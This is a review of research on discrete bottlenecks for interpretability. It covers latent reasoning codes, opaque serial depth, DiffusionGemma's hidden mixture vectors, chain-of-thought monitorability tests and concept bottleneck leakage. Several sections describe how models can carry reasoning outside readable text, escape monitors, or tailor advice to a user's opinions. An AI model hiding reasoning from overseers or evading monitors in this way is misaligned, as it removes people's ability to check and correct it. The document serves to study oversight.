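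The readers could also predict the effect of changing a code. If a researcher replaces the code for "addition" with the code for "subtraction", a reader who understands the message should be able to say how the answer will change. This would test both the model's use of the code and the reader's understanding of it.

CIRF would be the easiest system to test with human readers, since a person could learn its 32 codes in an afternoon. Some readers would need to see the message without its result tokens, because otherwise they could follow the numbers and ignore the codes. Repeating the test with 128, 512 and 2,048 codes would show whether near-duplicate codes confuse people.

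With Discrete Latent Reasoning, the test would measure the decoder and the codes together, so researchers would also need to check whether changing a code changes the decoded text and the model's answer in the same way. For Abstract Chain-of-Thought, researchers would first have to try to write a dictionary of the codes by collecting the prompts and positions where each one appears. If most of the reasoning happens in the hidden states, the codes may not have stable meanings.

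## Ordinary text as the bottleneck in released language models

Most released language models still write out their reasoning in ordinary text, which is also a discrete bottleneck. Each token comes from a finite vocabulary, which has roughly 260,000 entries in Google's Gemma models, or about 18 bits per token. Nobody could learn that many entries from scratch, but anyone who reads English already knows most of them, so nearly all of the effort goes into reading. Ramji and colleagues' model wrote an average of 1,671 tokens per competition maths problem, which would take a person about five minutes to read.

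A reader can know the words and still not follow the reasoning. Emmons and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, score the reasoning of five models on hard problems. Average legibility was between 97.3% and 99.9% of the maximum, and average coverage between 95.3% and 99.4%. Scores fell sharply when the researchers garbled the text or deleted steps, so the rater seems to detect obvious faults. But they scored only reasoning that led to correct answers and didn't have people repeat the ratings. High coverage doesn't show that the model reached its answer by the reasoning in the text.

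### Opaque serial depth

A transformer does some of its work in hidden states between one token and the next. The amount it can do there partly determines how much reasoning it could leave out of the text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes measuring this amount by opaque serial depth, the length of a model's longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through a point people can interpret, such as a written token.

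To calculate it, they describe the model as a circuit of simple operations, each with one or two inputs, and count the operations along the longest path between interpretable points. Many circuits can compute the same function, and the formal definition uses the shallowest one of reasonable size. Finding that circuit is usually impractical, so the published figures are upper bounds based on a single known circuit.

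Their worked example is a tiny network with one input, two layers of four neurons, and one output. The first layer multiplies the input by its weights (one step) and applies an activation function (one step). Each neuron in the second layer multiplies its four inputs by its weights in parallel (one step), adds the results in pairs (two steps), and applies its activation function (one step). The output takes one step to multiply and two to add. The depth is therefore $2 + 4 + 3 = 9$.

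Opaque serial depth measures how long a chain of reasoning a model could carry out without writing text, not how many bits the chain contains. Operations that run in parallel add nothing to it. In an ordinary transformer, information moves from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. It can get from a high layer back to a low one only if the model writes a token, so any chain of reasoning too long for one pass through the layers has to go through the text. For the Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds on this depth from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. A model that feeds its final hidden state back into itself instead of a token has no such limit, because its opaque serial depth grows with the length of its reasoning.

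### DiffusionGemma's canvas and vectors

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model released by Google DeepMind, where Engels and colleagues also work. DiffusionGemma adapts an ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, to fill in a canvas of 256 tokens together, rather than one after another, and revise it over up to 48 steps.

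The canvas starts as random tokens. At each step, the model processes the prompt and the whole canvas, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each position, and samples one token per position. It keeps the sampled token where the probabilities are concentrated on one or a few tokens, and puts in a new random token everywhere else. It makes this choice again at every step, so a kept token can still change later. For longer responses, the model adds the finished canvas to the prompt and starts a new canvas.

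A person can read the canvas between steps, but the model also passes on a dense vector for each position:

$$s_i = \sum_v p_i(v)\, e_v$$

Here $p_i(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $i$, and $e_v$ is the model's internal vector for that token. Suppose "cat" has a probability of 60% and "dog" 40%. The canvas can contain only one of the two words, but the vector is a mixture of both. These vectors bypass the canvas, so the model can keep several possible tokens under consideration without showing them.

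If the vectors are unreadable, a chain of operations can run through all 48 steps without reaching an interpretable point. The upper bound on opaque serial depth is then 608,016, or 28.6 times the figure for Gemma 4 26B A4B (21,235). If people can read everything that passes between steps, the longest such chain covers only one step, and the bound falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma figure.

The ratio of 28.6 is for the worst case. DiffusionGemma normally stops after 12 to 16 steps, which cuts its depth to about a third. The ratio also compares two upper bounds, so the true ratio could differ. The software that computed the bounds counts a sorting operation that both models use only for efficiency. This may be why Gemma 4 26B A4B has a higher bound than the larger Gemma 4 31B (13,750), which doesn't need the sorting.

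### Cutting the vectors down to a few tokens

Engels and colleagues tested whether the model needs all the information in its vectors. At each position, they kept the probabilities of the most likely tokens and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, which erased the differences among the less likely tokens. They then rebuilt the vector from the altered probabilities and passed it to the next step.

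They tried two rules for choosing the tokens, one that kept a fixed number and one that kept every token above a certain probability. Keeping the top 8 tokens, or those above 3%, was enough to match the unmodified model on tests of coding, competition maths and graduate-level science. Keeping fewer tokens tended to lower performance.

This worked without retraining, whereas Tamkin and colleagues' codebooks lowered accuracy on ordinary text even after the whole network had been trained with them. DiffusionGemma probably did better because its vectors are already mixtures of token vectors, so a suitable dictionary already existed.

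The cut-down vectors can still carry much more information than a single token. A choice of 8 tokens from 260,000 can carry about 129 bits, compared with 18 for one token. The vectors also keep each chosen token's exact probability, which could add more information. Like Mack and colleagues' parity features, they are therefore sparse but not strictly discrete. Rounding the probabilities to a few levels would show whether the model depends on their exact values.

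### What the kept tokens were

The depth of 1.1 times Gemma's applies only if people can interpret the kept tokens. To check this, Engels and colleagues ran DiffusionGemma on 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, and compared each kept token with the model's final text. They counted a token as explained if it matched, or was similar in meaning to, a final token at the same position or up to ten positions away. They treated all other tokens as uninterpretable.

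With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of the kept tokens were explained even in the first steps, when the canvas is least settled. Most were guesses at words that ended up in or near the same position.

Keeping the top 8 tokens left many more unexplained, especially in later steps. By then, the model usually gave almost all the probability to one token, so the other seven were close to arbitrary. They may be harmless noise, but Engels and colleagues point out that they could also carry hidden reasoning, so an overseer can't ignore them.

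A fixed number of tokens is therefore a poor fit for a model whose uncertainty varies. If one token has a probability of 99%, the threshold keeps only that token, while the fixed rule adds seven more that the overseer has to read and can't explain. If five tokens have a probability of about 20% each, the threshold keeps all five. Both rules preserved performance, so the fixed rule's extra tokens made the messages harder to read with no measured benefit. This is some of the best evidence for adapting capacity to each input instead of fixing it in advance.

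The test of meaning was fairly lenient, however. A token could pass by matching any of 21 final tokens or any of the 50 nearest neighbours in meaning of each one, up to 1,071 tokens in all. That is only 0.4% of the vocabulary, so a random token would rarely pass, but commas and common words would pass often. The prompts were also mostly everyday requests, whereas the performance tests used hard problems. Intermediate tokens might be harder to explain on hard problems, where using them for calculations is more useful.

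### Reasoning that disappears from the final text

In one case study, Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" instead of 3 whenever a number ended in 3. The model sometimes put a 3 in the canvas, used it to work out later terms, and then replaced it with "Gold", so the finished text didn't show the 3 used in the calculation.

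In another, they asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer before the explanation. The model's leading answer was 9, but it changed to 8 after the model had filled in more of the explanation. Someone who read only the finished text might think the model had answered first and justified the answer afterwards.

The intermediate tokens show what happened in both cases, but reading them takes much longer. Even one token per position at each of 12 to 16 steps adds up to 3,072 to 4,096 tokens for each 256-token canvas. Engels and colleagues note that the extra tokens would also make automated monitoring more expensive.

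### Can a monitor tell what influenced the answer?

Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another language model, can detect particular facts about a model's behaviour from what that model writes. Engels and colleagues measured it with tests that Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025. In a typical test, the researchers add a hint to a question and find the cases where the hint changes the model's answer. The monitor then has to recognise the hint's influence from the model's text.

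The g-mean² score is the share of influenced cases that the monitor detects multiplied by the share of other cases that it clears. A monitor that detects 80% of the influenced cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every case or no cases scores zero.

DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 scored similarly when the monitor read only the finished reasoning and answers. DiffusionGemma wrote less reasoning on every test. Engels and colleagues would expect this to lower its scores, because Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor.

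The comparison covers only six of the 12 published test sets. On five others, the intervention had too little effect on at least one of the models. The last tests whether a model lies about completing a task, and DiffusionGemma never lied. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how well a monitor would detect deception. The responses also covered many canvases, and DiffusionGemma has to pass everything from one canvas to the next as text. A monitor might do worse if all the reasoning took place in one canvas.

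Engels and colleagues warn that their findings "need not apply in future latent reasoning models". DiffusionGemma builds its vectors from token vectors, which makes them easier to translate into words. A different design, a much larger canvas or extensive reinforcement learning could remove that advantage.

### A stricter standard for readable tokens

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule under which DiffusionGemma's vectors would probably not count as readable, even after the cuts. Under this rule, a point in the computation is interpretable only if the model learned to produce human-understandable output there by imitating human material. The rule also requires that developers have neither added tokens that lack a human-understandable meaning nor changed the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data.

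The rule excludes Ramji and colleagues' new tokens by name. It also excludes sums of several tokens' vectors, because such a sum has no clear equivalent in natural language. DiffusionGemma's vectors are weighted sums of this kind. If they don't count as readable, its depth remains far above Gemma's.

Engels and colleagues looked at what the mixtures contain, but a token that resembles the final text could still have another use inside the model. Sheffield and colleagues' rule doesn't require judging what the contents mean, and developers can apply it before they train a model. However, written reasoning would still count as interpretable under this rule even if later training had made it illegible. Sheffield and colleagues accept this and recommend reporting depth alongside direct tests of monitorability.

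### Longer reasoning and detection

The main drawback of text is the time it takes to read, so it would help overseers if models could write less without leaving out anything important. On easier problems, long reasoning may not improve accuracy. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) limits a model's reasoning to a set number of tokens and finds that accuracy levels off at 256 tokens on GSM8K and MATH-500. On AIME, a harder maths competition, the model never settled on an answer in many attempts, whatever the limit.

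A training experiment found that shorter reasoning made monitoring easier, the opposite of what Guan and colleagues' result suggests. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems with three different limits on response length, then measured g-mean² in four areas.

| Length limit in training | Maths | Code | Science | General | Average |
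|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 6,144 tokens | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 8,192 tokens | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Raising the limit from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens improved the model's performance slightly but lowered its average monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a high limit encourages rambling reasoning that is harder to monitor. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one small model, and most of the change is in code and maths.

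The two findings are compatible because Guan and colleagues varied how much a model reasons when it answers, whereas Xiong and colleagues varied how much it could write during training, which changes the model itself. Xiong and colleagues also found that models were less monitorable on harder problems, which usually take more reasoning. A long text may therefore be hard to monitor because of the problem's difficulty rather than the text's length.

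### Training models to be brief

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested pressure for brevity more directly. They trained three models, with four to eight billion parameters, using three methods:

- ThinkPrune cuts off any response that exceeds a fixed limit.
- L1 gives the model a target length in the prompt and penalises it for missing the target.
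- GLP rewards a correct response for being shorter than the model's other responses to the same problem.

With L1 tested at three target lengths, this gave 15 combinations of model and setting.

In one test of monitorability, the prompt contained information about the user's opinions, and the monitor had to detect whether the model had adjusted its advice to suit them. Shortening the reasoning by up to 70% did little harm, never lowering the score by more than 0.08. One short text still included the statement that "Greg is left leaning" before considering what Greg would want to hear, so a single sentence can be enough to reveal this kind of influence.

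The other test added a misleading remark to a medical question, such as a claim that most of the doctor's colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. Most of the trained models lost 0.1 or less. With L1's shortest target, 512 tokens, all three lost more than 0.2, and one fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

The drop depended more on how much training had compressed the model's reasoning than on the reasoning's final length. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote more than Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkPrune, yet Olmo3-7B scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. An overseer therefore can't rely on a single minimum token count for every model.

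The missing information also differed between models. When Qwen3-8B gave the misleading answer, the monitor judged that its reasoning had ignored the remark in 6% of cases before training and 40% after training with the shortest target. Qwen3-4B more often kept the remark but presented it as support for a medical argument. That text is legible but gives the reader the wrong reason for the answer.

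Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning helps predict the model's later answers. They gave a second model a question and the first model's answer, with and without the reasoning, and had it predict the first model's answer to a similar question. They measured how much of the gap to perfect prediction the reasoning closed, which would be 30% if it raised accuracy from 60% to 72%. This percentage fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings.

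Most of that loss came from the models becoming less consistent rather than from missing information in the text. Before training, for example, Olmo3-7B almost always based its diabetes predictions on a patient's glucose level, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. After training with an L1 target of 1,000 tokens, the reasoning still presented raised glucose as the main risk, but the answers no longer reliably followed that reasoning. The share of the gap that the reasoning closed on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

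Shorter reasoning didn't always have this effect. GLP made Qwen3-8B's reasoning 65% shorter while slightly improving predictions, from 29.8% of the gap to 33.1%. Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that one earlier study found no consistent effect of a length penalty on monitorability, while another found that a penalty reduced it in toy tasks. All of these monitors and predictors were language models, so the results don't show how much a person would miss.

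### Less monitorable at the same length

A newer model can also be harder to monitor than an older one that writes the same amount. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports, citing the model card, that Astra is significantly harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

Part of Astra's design increases opaque serial depth. Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique that runs some layers repeatedly and so does more of the reasoning outside the text (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*). OpenAI replied that it had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's (quoted in Sheffield et al.).

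If so, a fairly small increase in depth came with a substantial loss of monitorability. Recurrence may not be the main cause, because Astra presumably differs from earlier models in many other ways. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models better at predicting text can solve more problems without written reasoning, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also give models more control over their written reasoning. OpenAI expects these trends to make written reasoning harder to monitor as models become more capable.

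## Named concepts, and tests with human readers

Most of the codes in the experiments so far had no names, so someone had to work out what each one meant. In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), the designer chooses a list of named concepts in advance, such as "black wings" or "hooked bill". The network scores an image on every concept and then classifies it from those scores. The overseer still has to check that each score measures the concept it is named after.

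*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines a CBM as two functions in a row:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

Here $x$ is the image, $\hat{c}$ is the list of $k$ concept scores, and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class. The second function is usually a linear layer, so a concept's contribution to a class is its score multiplied by a weight. A person can list the largest contributions and read them as an explanation.

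In the original method, people had to label the training images with the concepts. For example, the bird dataset CUB has about 11,800 photographs of 200 species, labelled with 312 attributes. Later "label-free" methods get a list of concepts from a language model and score each image for those concepts with CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. These methods need no concept labels, so the list can grow to thousands of entries.

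### Scores that carry more than their names

A score between 0 and 1 can carry far more information than a yes or no. Suppose a network has only one concept, "black wings", and has to tell 200 species apart. It could give each black-winged species its own score above 0.5 and every other species its own score below 0.5. The scores would always be correct when rounded to yes or no, but the exact score would also identify the species, and even a linear final layer could decode it.

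Researchers call this information leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes it as information in the concept layer that comes from outside the concept set. Unlike a side path, leakage goes through the bottleneck, in a part of the message the reader doesn't know how to interpret.

A "hard" CBM rounds each score to yes or no before the final layer, which makes the concept layer a discrete bottleneck. This reduces the room for leakage but doesn't remove it, because 312 yes-or-no concepts have a nominal capacity of 312 bits, and identifying one of 200 species takes only 7.6 bits.

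One reason for leakage may be that concepts are often harder to recognise than the classes they are meant to explain. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) compared simple classifiers trained to recognise concepts with existing models that recognise the classes. They scored each model by how well it ranked the right images above the others, adjusting for how common the concept or class was. The median score was 65.9% for the bird species in CUB and 2.3% for the concepts. If a network recognises a bird's species more easily than its bill, it could infer the bill from the species, even though the explanation implies that it infers the species from the bill.

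*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance. The hard CBM stayed at or near chance, but LF-CBM, a widely used label-free model, was almost as accurate as it was with the true labels.

Other tests compare predicted concepts with true ones. The main leakage measure in *Measuring What Matters* (2026) is how much more a predicted concept reveals about the class than the concept's true value does. A standard CBM scored 0.052, a probabilistic version 0.108, and an energy-based version 0.002. The energy-based version scored low because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts, so a low leakage score can mean that the model hardly uses the bottleneck.

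Leakage can also be spread across many concepts or concentrated in a few. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares a standard CBM with LaBo, a label-free model, on photographs of faces. Their overall leakage was similar (41% and 42%), but LaBo's was spread thinly across every concept, while most of the standard CBM's was in a few concepts, notably "big lips" and "bald". An overseer could remove or distrust a few bad concepts, but can't do this when every concept leaks slightly.

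### Why random concepts can work

If a concept layer is large enough, its concepts don't have to mean anything. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved this for the common design in which both the concept layer and the final layer are linear. An image encoder describes each picture with $d$ numbers, and each of $k$ "concepts" is a sum of those numbers with random weights. Take any linear classifier that works directly on the $d$ numbers. The best linear classifier on the random concepts can copy its output with an expected squared error of at most

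$$E(k) \le \begin{cases} \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \dfrac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w \rVert^2 & \text{if } k < d \\ 0 & \text{if } k \ge d \end{cases}$$

where $w$ holds the original classifier's weights and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the encoder's output in any direction. Once $k$ reaches $d$, the final layer can undo the random mixing completely, much as one can solve $d$ equations for $d$ unknowns. High accuracy with a thousand concepts is therefore no evidence that the names are right.

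The proof requires graded scores because the final layer couldn't recover the encoder's numbers exactly from yes-or-no answers. But many random yes-or-no answers would still contain a lot of information about those numbers.

Srivastava and colleagues concluded that CBMs should be compared at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight for each class:

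$$\mathrm{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\{W_{ij} \neq 0\}$$

$C$ is the number of classes and $W_{ij}$ is the weight of concept $j$ for class $i$. If three classes use four, five and six concepts, the NEC is 5. The researchers recommend testing models at an NEC of 5 because a person can easily inspect that many concepts. They compared random concepts with LF-CBM and with their own model, VLG-CBM, which uses an object detector to check whether each concept is visible in the training images.

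| Dataset and image encoder | Random concepts | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

In the first four rows, limiting the NEC to 5 puts random concepts well behind VLG-CBM. In the last row, random concepts are only 7 points behind VLG-CBM and 15 points ahead of LF-CBM. That row uses the same photographs as the row above, so the difference comes from the encoder, whose features presumably already separate the species well. A low NEC therefore makes it harder, but not impossible, for meaningless concepts to succeed.

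NEC also limits only how many concepts a reader has to check per class. The reader may still have a large dictionary to learn, because with 200 species and five concepts each, the final layer can use up to 1,000 different concepts.

A model that uses many concepts can't be made easier to read by showing only the top few. Srivastava and colleagues kept the five largest weights for each CUB species and deleted the rest. This changed 49% of LF-CBM's decisions and 81% of LaBo's, so an overseer who saw only those five concepts would often read an explanation that leads to a different answer from the model's. Only 0.12% of decisions changed for VLG-CBM, which they had trained to use about five concepts per class.

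VLG-CBM also has a leakage problem. When the researchers label a training image, they run the detector only for concepts on the list for that image's class. If "black wings" is on the list for crows but not for blackbirds, a photograph of a blackbird gets the label "no black wings", so the concept partly encodes whether the bird is a crow. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) identifies this as a remaining source of leakage. It may help explain why *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* measured 92% leakage for VLG-CBM on faces, though the model largely avoided leakage on another dataset.

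### Accurate answers from wrong concepts

NEC counts concepts without checking whether they are true of the image. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, propose a measure that does. Clarity is the harmonic mean of three fractions:

$$\mathrm{Clarity} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{S} + \dfrac{1}{P} + \dfrac{1}{A}}$$

$S$ (sparsity) is the fraction of concepts that are inactive for an image, $P$ (precision) is the fraction of active concepts that match people's labels, and $A$ is classification accuracy. A harmonic mean is low if any of its parts is low, so high accuracy can't make up for low precision.

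The concept scores for CUB came from two sources, a predictor trained on people's labels and CLIP without extra training. Each source was tested with several methods of choosing which concepts to activate. The table shows two of those methods, with the number of active concepts calculated from the published sparsity.

| Concept scores | Selection method | Accuracy | Active concepts per image | Precision | Clarity |
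|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | $\ell_0$ | 83.2% | 51 | 15% | 0.33 |
| CLIP | Bernoulli | 76.4% | 14 | 18% | 0.38 |
| Trained predictor | $\ell_0$ | 80.0% | 49 | 34% | 0.56 |
| Trained predictor | Bernoulli | 77.5% | 11 | 54% | 0.72 |

The CLIP model is the most accurate at classification, naming the species correctly in 83% of photographs, but the attributes it picks are the least often correct, at 15%. That is not much better than choosing attributes at random, which would be right about 9% of the time, since two birds illustrated in the paper have 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes. Panousis and Marcos call this the flexibility-interpretability trade-off. A model can classify more accurately if it can use a concept for something other than what its name describes, but its explanation is then mostly false.

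The loss of accuracy from using fewer, more precise concepts can be fairly small. With the trained predictor, switching from $\ell_0$ to Bernoulli cuts the number of active concepts from 49 to 11 and raises precision from 34% to 54%, while accuracy falls by 2.5 points. Even then, almost half the concepts shown to a reader are wrong according to the human labels.

Clarity is a better guide to truthfulness than to reading effort. If the last model in the table activated 21 concepts instead of 11 at the same precision and accuracy, its sparsity would fall only from 0.97 to 0.93 and its Clarity from 0.72 to 0.71, even though the reader would have nearly twice as many concepts to read. Clarity also requires human labels for every image, and most large concept lists don't have them.

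### Choosing fewer concepts

A designer can also start with a large pool of unnamed features and keep only those the task needs. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) does this with features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It first trains an ordinary black-box classifier as a teacher, then trains a simple student to match it, starting with one feature. In each round, the method finds the images where the student matches the teacher worst, looks for features in the regions that influence the teacher but not the student, and adds the feature that best accounts for the remaining difference.

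On five of six image datasets, the selected sets were 16 to 60 times smaller than the full set of active SAE features. On the sixth, a dataset of skin lesions, the selected set was half as large as the full one. Accuracy was close to the teacher's or better on all six.

A feature's coherence is the similarity in meaning among the images or image regions that most activate it. Removing parts of the selection method made the feature sets larger, less coherent and less accurate. On average, the full method kept 145 features, with a coherence of 0.362 and accuracy 0.4 points below the teacher's. Random selection kept 231 features, with a coherence of 0.272 and accuracy 2.1 points below the teacher's. This shows that good selection can make a set smaller, more coherent and more accurate, but not that a smaller set is always more coherent. On news articles, with a weaker teacher, the method kept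 30 of 9,710 features, but the interpretability score fell from 0.157 to 0.094 and accuracy fell from 88% to 71%.

Another part of AnyBottle varies the message length. During the student's final training, the researchers repeatedly cut off the list of features at a random point, so the student learned to answer from any number of them and could stop as soon as it was confident enough. It passed 90% confidence after two features for a photograph of a gorilla and three for a boxer dog. A photograph of a polar bear took 14 features to reach 95%. An overseer would have little to read for easy images, but the student may also stop early on an image it has confidently misclassified.

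The features have graded strengths. Stammer and colleagues also tried discrete features, which worked but usually required a larger set to reach the same accuracy. A designer who makes the features discrete to limit leakage may therefore have to give the reader more of them.

Smaller sets of features are practical to name carefully, for example by editing images to see what changes a feature's activation. Naming methods that take less work can be unreliable. Ramaswamy and colleagues named 123 units of one network using two sets of labelled photographs, and 60 got very different names. One unit was named "pool table" with the first set and "horse" with the second. Stammer and colleagues recommend that people check the automatic names, which is feasible for a few dozen features but not for thousands. They also warn that a student will copy any shortcut the teacher uses. A short list should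 make such a shortcut easier to spot, but they didn't test this with people.

### Captions as the bottleneck

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of concepts with ordinary sentences. A multimodal model describes each image in several captions, usually five. A filter removes the names of classes and broader groups, and a separate text classifier predicts the class from the remaining text.

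This classifier scored 76.9% on CUB, compared with 58.6% to 70.1% for five CBMs that use convolutional image networks and 84% to 87% for two that use vision transformers. On 102 kinds of flower it scored 84.2%, while the five CBMs with reported scores all exceeded 94%. The comparison is rough because the methods use different image networks, but captions may omit petal details that people rarely describe.

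Cagliyan and colleagues describe the design as leakage-free by construction. The classifier never sees the image, and the caption model is frozen, so training can't teach it to hide information in its wording. This closes the side path and removes the main incentive for leakage. However, information could still leak if the caption model recognises a species and habitually describes it with certain words. The classifier could learn that "vibrant" usually goes with one species, although a reader would take the word as general praise. The filter wouldn't catch this because it only removes class names.

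To test whether the text affects the answer, the researchers took captions from the 20 classes with the most errors and added the phrase most strongly associated with the correct class. Accuracy rose by 12 to 14 points on three datasets, for example from 41.7% to 55.5% on CUB. The classifier clearly responds to the phrases, but an improvement was likely because the researchers had ranked them by how much they raised the correct class's score. The added phrase also didn't have to be true of the image. It would be useful to know how often a typical phrase from a wrong class makes the classifier change a correct answer.

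### How much people can use

People may still be unable to use better concepts. A display of concepts can be useful in several ways: people may like it, read it quickly, use it to predict the model's behavior, or use it to find the model's faults. An overseer mostly needs to find faults. Prediction also matters, because an overseer who knows what to expect can notice when the model does something else. Reading speed determines how many cases one person can check. Preference matters mainly because people may not use a display they dislike.

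Ramaswamy and colleagues measured most of these outcomes in one experiment with 125 people recruited online. Each person saw ten images with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, or with example images instead of concepts. Participants who saw concepts marked which ones were present in each image. The display used their marks to calculate a score for each of four classes, and they had to say which class the model had predicted. Afterwards, the researchers showed participants how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts matched the model, and asked which size they preferred.

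| Display | Median time per image | Concepts present that people recognised | Correct predictions of the model | Preferred this size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% | 28% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% | 33% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% | 21% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% | – |

The prediction figures for concepts come from applying the displayed formula to people's marks.

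Going from 8 to 32 concepts made people much slower and worse at recognising each concept, but their predictions were about equally accurate. If the four groups were the same size, each had about 31 people, which is too few to detect a difference of a few points in prediction accuracy.

### Preference and trust

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using at most 32 concepts. This is a reasonable summary of what people will accept, since only 6% of participants preferred 64. But the study did not measure how many concepts people can understand, because nobody worked through an explanation with 64 concepts and participants could not choose a number between 32 and 64. Preferences also depended on the trade-off shown in the chart. One participant favoured 16 concepts because explanations of that size were nearly as correct as larger ones. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and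 the researchers note that a developer looking for a bug might accept more concepts.

Panousis and Marcos studied trust instead of preference. They showed 50 people the active concepts for 30 images each and asked whether the model had classified each image correctly, on a five-point scale from "almost sure it's wrong" to "almost sure it's right". Each model's average trust rating had a correlation of 0.97 with its Clarity score and 0.94 with its precision alone.

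The reported p-values imply that these correlations come from only eight models, so the small advantage of Clarity over precision means little. Trust correlated negatively with accuracy (–0.47). This could easily be chance with so few models, but there is no sign that people trusted the more accurate models more.

An overseer needs to trust a model's correct classifications and doubt its incorrect ones. Average trust across both kinds can't measure this, because it also rises when people believe the model's mistakes. Each question in the prototype-choice study by Peng and colleagues had a right answer, but people were choosing a model rather than judging its output.

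### Reading time and new terms

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) varied the length of an explanation separately from the number of new terms in it. Participants read if-then rules that supposedly predicted which foods or medicines would suit an alien, a setting chosen so that they could not rely on prior knowledge. They used the rules to choose a recommendation, check one already given, or decide whether a change in the alien's circumstances would alter the result.

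The researchers recruited 900 people for six experiments but kept only 367, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. The results therefore come from people who could already do the task. Participants were to prioritize accuracy over speed.

Each extra line of rules added about one second to the response time, and each extra term in a rule's output added about two. The effect of length was statistically clear in only one of the two settings. Each new concept (a combination of conditions that the rules reused) added about six seconds in both settings. Going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds, compared with about nine for going from two lines to ten.

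People were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when the display named each new concept and defined it separately than when it spelled out the conditions in place. The names made the message shorter, but people had to look up the definitions. Codes may slow readers for the same reason, since a code is also a short name defined elsewhere.

However, each question introduced a new alien, so participants had little chance to memorise any terms. An overseer who uses the same 32 codes for months would eventually stop looking them up. The experiment is therefore a better guide to the effort of using a new or retrained codebook than a familiar one.

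None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because people spent more time on harder rules, and they expect that harder rules would have caused more errors under a time limit. An overseer with a queue of cases would often face such a limit.

### Predicting the model

In the largest of these studies, a smaller explanation helped people predict a model's output. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model that used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some people saw the model's calculation, including the weight on each feature, and others saw only its prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments, all eight features of each one, and the same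 predicted prices.

In the first two experiments, with 1,250 and 750 people, participants guessed the model's prediction before seeing it. Those who saw the calculation with two features guessed most accurately. Those who saw the calculation with eight did worst, even compared with people who saw no calculation. This last result came from an unplanned analysis, but it appeared in both experiments.

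This differs from Ramaswamy and colleagues' result, where the number of concepts made no clear difference to prediction. Their display did the arithmetic, so people only had to recognise concepts, whereas people in the apartment study had to do the sums themselves. The best size for prediction may therefore depend on how much of the calculation the reader has to do.

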